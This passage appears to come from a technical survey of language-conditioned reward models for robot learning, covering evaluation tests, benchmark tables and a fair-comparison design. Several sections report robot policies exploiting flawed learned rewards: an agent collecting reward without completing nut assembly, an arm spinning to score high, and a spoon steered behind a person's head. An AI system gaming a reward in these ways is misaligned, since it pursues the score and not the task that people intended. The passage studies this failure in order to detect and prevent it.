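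On 180 pairs from the new tasks, RoboLongR scored the correct order above a shuffled one 90% of the time, compared with 55% for ReWiND. The test shuffles resemble those in training, and the model might recognize them by the cuts between segments. As a partial check, the researchers replaced segments with matching ones from other demonstrations, which also leaves cuts but keeps the order. This lowered the average score by 0.05, while shuffling lowered it by 0.40.

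Robots trained with RoboLongR succeeded in 31.8% of attempts at the 18 tasks, compared with 22.6% for ReWiND. The success rate fell to 28.9% without the recurrent memory and to 24.3% without the shuffled examples. Examples in which the history changes the correct score may therefore help more than the memory. The method still needed 20 demonstrations of each new task to start the robot off, and a success signal to correct the reward model when failures repeatedly scored high.

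Shuffling also causes a problem when an instruction doesn't specify the order of the steps. If every demonstration of setting a table puts the fork down before the knife, the shuffled examples train the model to give no credit to a robot that starts with the knife.

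## Testing and comparing representations before use

RoboLongR's comparison of correct and shuffled orders is one of several tests that can reveal a weakness in a reward model before any robot trains on its score. Most need only recorded attempts, so a builder can run those first and leave policy training, which takes far longer, until last.

### Matched and mismatched instructions

The easiest test to run takes one successful video for each of several tasks and scores every video with every instruction. Liang and colleagues arranged such scores in a grid for Robometer and its competitors, then calculated the share of the total score that came from videos paired with their own instructions. Suppose there are four kitchen tasks, and the video for one of them scores 0.9 with its own instruction and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with the others. The matched share for this video is 0.9/1.5 = 60%. A model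 that ignores the instruction would get 25%.

The grid shows whether the score depends on the language at all, but the result also depends on how different the tasks are. When Liang and colleagues picked tasks at random, Robometer separated matched from mismatched pairs better than the other models. In their drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues changed only which drawer the instruction named. When it named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It recognized that a drawer was being opened but not which drawer the instruction meant. Some mismatched instructions should therefore name another visible object, which also prevents a model from passing the test just by checking whether the named object is present.

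A builder can also test a reward model by keeping the video the same and narrowing the instruction. If a robot has put away only the left of two cups, "put the left cup away" is complete and "put both cups away" is not, so the narrower instruction should score higher. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, ran this test as part of a benchmark of 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. General-purpose VLMs that received the whole video usually passed. SOLE-R1 and the Robo-Dopamine models scored the narrower instruction higher in fewer than half of the cases.

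### Ranking attempts, and a scorer that reads the clock

The next test compares the final scores of failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task. A high VOC can't replace this test. Suppose a scorer ignores both the video and the instruction and returns the fraction of the video that has elapsed. For ten frames, it returns 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These scores rise with every frame, so VOC is 1. But the failed, partial and successful attempts all end with a score of 1. All three pairs tie, so none is in the right or the wrong order, and Kendall's tau is (0 − 0)/3 = 0.

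If the scorer returned seconds instead of a fraction, tau would depend on the lengths of the recordings. If someone stops failed attempts after 20 seconds and partial ones after 40, and successes take 60, tau is 1 even though the scorer still ignores the video. If failed and partial attempts instead run to a 60-second limit and successes take 40, tau is −2/3. A builder therefore has to make sure that recording length doesn't predict the outcome.

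Liang, Lin and colleagues included the elapsed-time scorer in their benchmark. They also compared moments one second apart to test whether scores drop when the robot loses progress. The last column gives the F1 for detecting these drops.

| Scorer | VOC | Kendall's tau | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
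| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The elapsed-time scorer has a higher VOC than every real model. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose VLM, ranks attempts better than Robometer does. But GPT-6.1 Sol received the whole video, so its result doesn't show how well it could reward an attempt in progress.

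All the models are poor at detecting lost progress. Robometer detected 26% of the drops in progress, and only 18% of the drops it reported were real. In one recording, a robot that was putting books back knocked over the shelf. Of the nine models plotted, five lowered their scores at that point, and two ended with higher scores than before.

Falls need a separate column because about nine in ten changes are rises. A predictor that always answers "rising" would be right about 90% of the time. Its F1 would be about 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, an average of 0.47, better than half of the specialized single-camera models.

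A good overall ranking can also hide one kind of failure. Luo and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, a quantity called AUROC. For Robometer on the starting policy's attempts to open the middle drawer, it was 0.85. Against attempts that opened the wrong drawer, it was only 0.54, barely better than chance. If λ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer, then

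overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures).

About 17% of the failures were of this kind, so the weighted average is roughly 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85. The other failures mostly accomplished little and were easy to reject. On a related set of attempts, Robometer's separate success prediction was positive for 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of the real successes, although it had produced no false positives in the bowl task. Builders should therefore label failures by type and report results for each type separately.

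### Changing one thing at a time

Next, the builder can test which changes make a model less accurate. To test a change in wording or camera, the builder can reuse the same physical attempt, so the correct score stays the same. For other changes, which need new recordings, comparing rankings is safer than comparing individual scores.

| Change | Keep the same | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The video | Scores for different phrasings |
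| Camera | The attempt, filmed from two positions | Scores for the two videos |
| Object | Action, robot and camera | How well the model ranks attempts |
| Task | Objects, robot and camera | How well the model ranks attempts |
| Robot | Task, objects and camera | How well the model ranks attempts |

For the first row, Liang, Lin and colleagues point to RoboRMBench, a benchmark that uses 2,390 trajectories to test whether rewards stay the same under paraphrases. A builder should also score identical inputs several times to measure how much the output varies by chance. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that switching the main camera changed a model's judgement of direction more often than rerunning the model did.

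A new camera position can also hide the evidence needed to judge the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues compared sufficient and insufficient views of the same moments in the same attempts. With insufficient views, the average F1 for rises and falls dropped from 0.58 to 0.53 for Robometer and from 0.57 to 0.45 for RynnValue-4B, which estimates the time left until completion. None of the models could report that a view was insufficient, so a low score can mean either that the robot failed or that something blocked the camera. For the five models that accept each camera as a separate input, an insufficient main view plus two other cameras gave better results than the sufficient view alone.

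These tests show what caused a failure but not how changes interact. A model may work with a new camera and with a new ladle, yet fail when the new camera shows the new ladle from behind. A final set of recordings should therefore change several things at once, as in Liang and colleagues' test of Robometer in unfamiliar scenes.

### Checking the starting policy's failures

Just before training, a builder can test how the reward model scores the failures that the policy already makes. Luo and colleagues propose the following steps:

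1. Run the starting policy without training it.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

If wrong-object failures earn a higher average reward than the attempts they replace, training is likely to make them more common. In the drawer task, they can replace any other attempt, so their average should be compared with that of all attempts. In a second task, the robot must stack a red cube on a block, with a similar cube beside it as a decoy. The starting policy picks a cube by position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the target, and the average for decoy stacks should be compared with that of successful stacks.

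| Task and reward | Wrong-object failures, average score | Attempts they replace, average score | Share of wrong-object failures, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

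The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of these predictions were made before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos.

The last two rows show the effect of changing the representation. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to the same Robometer. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. In the stacking task, this change raised success from 19% to 82%.

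But re-rendering also discards any damage to those objects. If a robot knocks the pan off the stove while carrying out "pick up the spoon", the new images show the pan still on the stove. The method suits instructions where only the named objects matter, and it needs a simulator that can reset the others.

The check can't find a failure that the starting policy never makes. For that, the builder has to train a policy.

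### When the reward rises and success doesn't

During training, the builder should measure true success separately from the learned reward, using simulator state or human judgement. If the reward keeps rising while success stalls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.

In a nut-assembly task reported in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a frozen VLM gave a reward of 1 or 0, and it often gave 1 before the assembly was complete. The agent collected more and more reward during training but never completed the task.

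If both the reward and success stay low, as in most of SOLE-R1's failures, the score may be too flat or noisy to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed videos of attempts and found three common errors in all the models they tested. The models missed brief events, misjudged partly hidden objects, and gave moderate scores when the robot was merely close to the goal or lined up with it.

Success can also rise along with a particular failure, as it did in the simulated drawer task. Luo and colleagues then ran those policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each row:

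| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's success signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The success rates of the three trained policies are too close to tell apart. The problem appears in the wrong-drawer column. Comparison with the policy trained on the simulator's signal shows that the reward caused the problem, because the rest of the training was the same.

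Policy training tests the whole system, not just the progress score. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues point out that exploration, the policy's architecture, and the environment's resets and dynamics all affect the result. The policy's performance therefore doesn't prove whether the score measures progress correctly.

Offline rankings can still predict training results. Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer on data from the LIBERO simulator, and their tau values on unseen tasks were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92. On two of those tasks, the version with the highest tau also trained policies most efficiently. VOC would have been a worse guide, because its values of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.98 reverse the order of the first two versions. The researchers chose tasks that an agent can eventually learn from a success signal alone, so the result may not apply to harder ones.

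### Hand-coded features with and without a learned one

The same tests can compare representations if everything else is held constant. Katz, Maleki and colleagues came close to such a comparison in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), a driving study without language. Fifteen licensed drivers chose between pairs of simulated trajectories. One reward model used four hand-coded features, which measured lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance. The other added a fifth feature computed by a small neural network.

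Each driver answered 100 questions, of which 70 trained the network and 30 helped select its best versions. Every driver then answered the same 75 test questions. The learned feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best.

The study shows that the hand-coded list was incomplete, but it didn't test the network on its own, so it doesn't show that learned features are better. The trajectories may also have hidden part of the network's value, because the researchers generated them by optimizing rewards built from the four hand-coded features. Behaviour that those features can't describe was probably rare.

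The learned feature also couldn't distinguish a car 10 metres ahead from one 10 metres behind, because the network received the distance to the other car but not its direction. When the researchers added an input that depended on which car was in front, one driver's learned feature showed a preference for being ahead, but the input didn't have this effect for every driver.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

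Katz and colleagues measured how well the rewards predicted people's choices, but a reward that predicts choices well can still train bad behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues showed this in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Their reward models used measured state and no language. The preferences came from a known true reward, so they could compare policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons.

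| Task | Correct predictions on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The cause was causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the desired behaviour in the training data but isn't the reason for the preference. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in good states, and the trained arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45.0 points and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4, so the reinforcement learning had successfully optimised a faulty reward.

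In most training attempts for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth has a position of +10, and one 10 centimetres behind it has a position of −10. For attempts from the front, "a lower position value is better" and "a shorter distance to the mouth is better" predict the same choices. The network learned the first rule, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

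The test pairs came from the same sources as the training pairs, so they contained no spinning arms and few spoons behind heads. In other experiments, high accuracy on such pairs did not reliably predict how good the trained policy would be. With noisy preferences, a model that was 99.5% accurate on validation data trained a worse policy than one that was 98.5% accurate. A builder should therefore train a policy on the score, add its attempts to the ranking test, and run the test again. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same problem and compares it to a game where the coin is always on the right and an agent learns to run right instead of fetching the coin.

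Tien, He and colleagues also changed what the reward model received:

- **Irrelevant measurements removed.** In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of measurements removed. In the feeding task it didn't improve, because there the model misused a relevant measurement.
- **Food hidden from the reward model.** Success at feeding was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the reward model received all the relevant measurements. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also lacked this information but trained on the true reward reached 99.0%, so the reward model needed it and the policy did not.
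- **A hand-made feature added.** For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, although the model already had all the measurements it needed. A feature that indicated whether the robot had scratched successfully improved performance dramatically.

The scratching result is evidence for using hand-designed features when the right combination of measurements is hard to learn. But this feature contains most of the answer, so the result doesn't show that a simpler feature, such as contact force, would have helped as much.

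### Comparisons that include language

Two recent studies use language, though neither isolates the effect of the representation. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 24 simulated manipulation tasks. Given images and an instruction, the model learns to rank states the way a hand-written reward does, but that reward uses simulator state that a real robot wouldn't have. This design tests how much of an existing state-based reward a model can recover from images. It can't show whether state or images would work better for learning what people want, because the state-based reward serves as the correct answer.

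*Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (2025) compares complete reward methods by using each in the same policy training. In VLM-CaR, a VLM writes a reward program and refines it on five expert and five random attempts. In RL-VLM-F, a network learns a reward from a VLM's preferences between pairs of images. The paper's own method, T²-VLM, tracks subgoals that a VLM proposes. T²-VLM did about as well as the environment's own reward and better than the other two methods. RL-VLM-F did poorly in one simulator, and its results varied more in another. The paper suggests that the discrete actions made the images hard for the VLM to compare and that the learned reward was unstable. The methods differ in their labels and training as well as their inputs, so these results don't show whether programs are a better representation than images.

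### Designing a fair comparison

No experiment has compared LEARN and PixL2R on the same tasks, although the same researchers built both on the same general scheme. This is probably because neither fits the other's environment without changes. LEARN counts discrete actions, which the arm in Meta-World doesn't have, and PixL2R takes three camera views, while Montezuma's Revenge has one screen. Their published results can't be compared directly either, because the tasks, the descriptions and the methods of selecting tasks all differ. Cao and colleagues came closest by testing frames on LEARN's tasks, but much of what happens in Montezuma's Revenge can already be inferred from the button presses.

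The two models also differ in two ways at once. LEARN uses a summary of actions that a person chose, and PixL2R learns its own summary of images. A fair experiment would separate the source of the information from the way the model summarizes it:

| | From measured state | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a person | Distance to the pan, from the simulator | Distance to the pan, from an object detector |
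| Learned | A network that receives all positions and speeds | A network that receives the frames |

A fifth condition could use action frequencies, with continuous actions sorted into bins. If the two state-based conditions did well and the two image-based ones did badly, the problem would be extracting information from images. If the two learned conditions did badly, a lack of training data would be the more likely cause.

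All the representations should be compared on the same recorded attempts, including failures, with the same descriptions and the same training and test sets. The instructions also have to be varied, because a set mostly about speed and distance would favour measured state, and one mostly about folding or stirring would favour images. For the same reason, the results should be reported separately for each type of instruction.

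When researchers compare representations, they should use the same loss, the same method of combining the representation with the language, and the same number of settings tried for each. They should also train several reward models separately for each condition, rather than just one as in PixL2R's comparisons.

The policy learner's algorithm, number of steps, starting policy and language reward weight should be the same for every representation compared. Agents trained on the true success signal and agents with no language reward would show how much room there is for improvement.

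The held-out tasks should exclude close relatives of the training tasks. The person who designs the features must finish before finding out what the held-out tasks are. Otherwise the hand-designed conditions would benefit from information that was unavailable for the learned ones. The researchers should also separately record the hours spent designing features and labelling data, since both add to the work of building a reward model.

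The experiment also needs more trials than most robot studies use. If success rates are near 50% and each condition gets 20 trials, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points takes 200 trials per condition, spread over several trained policies.
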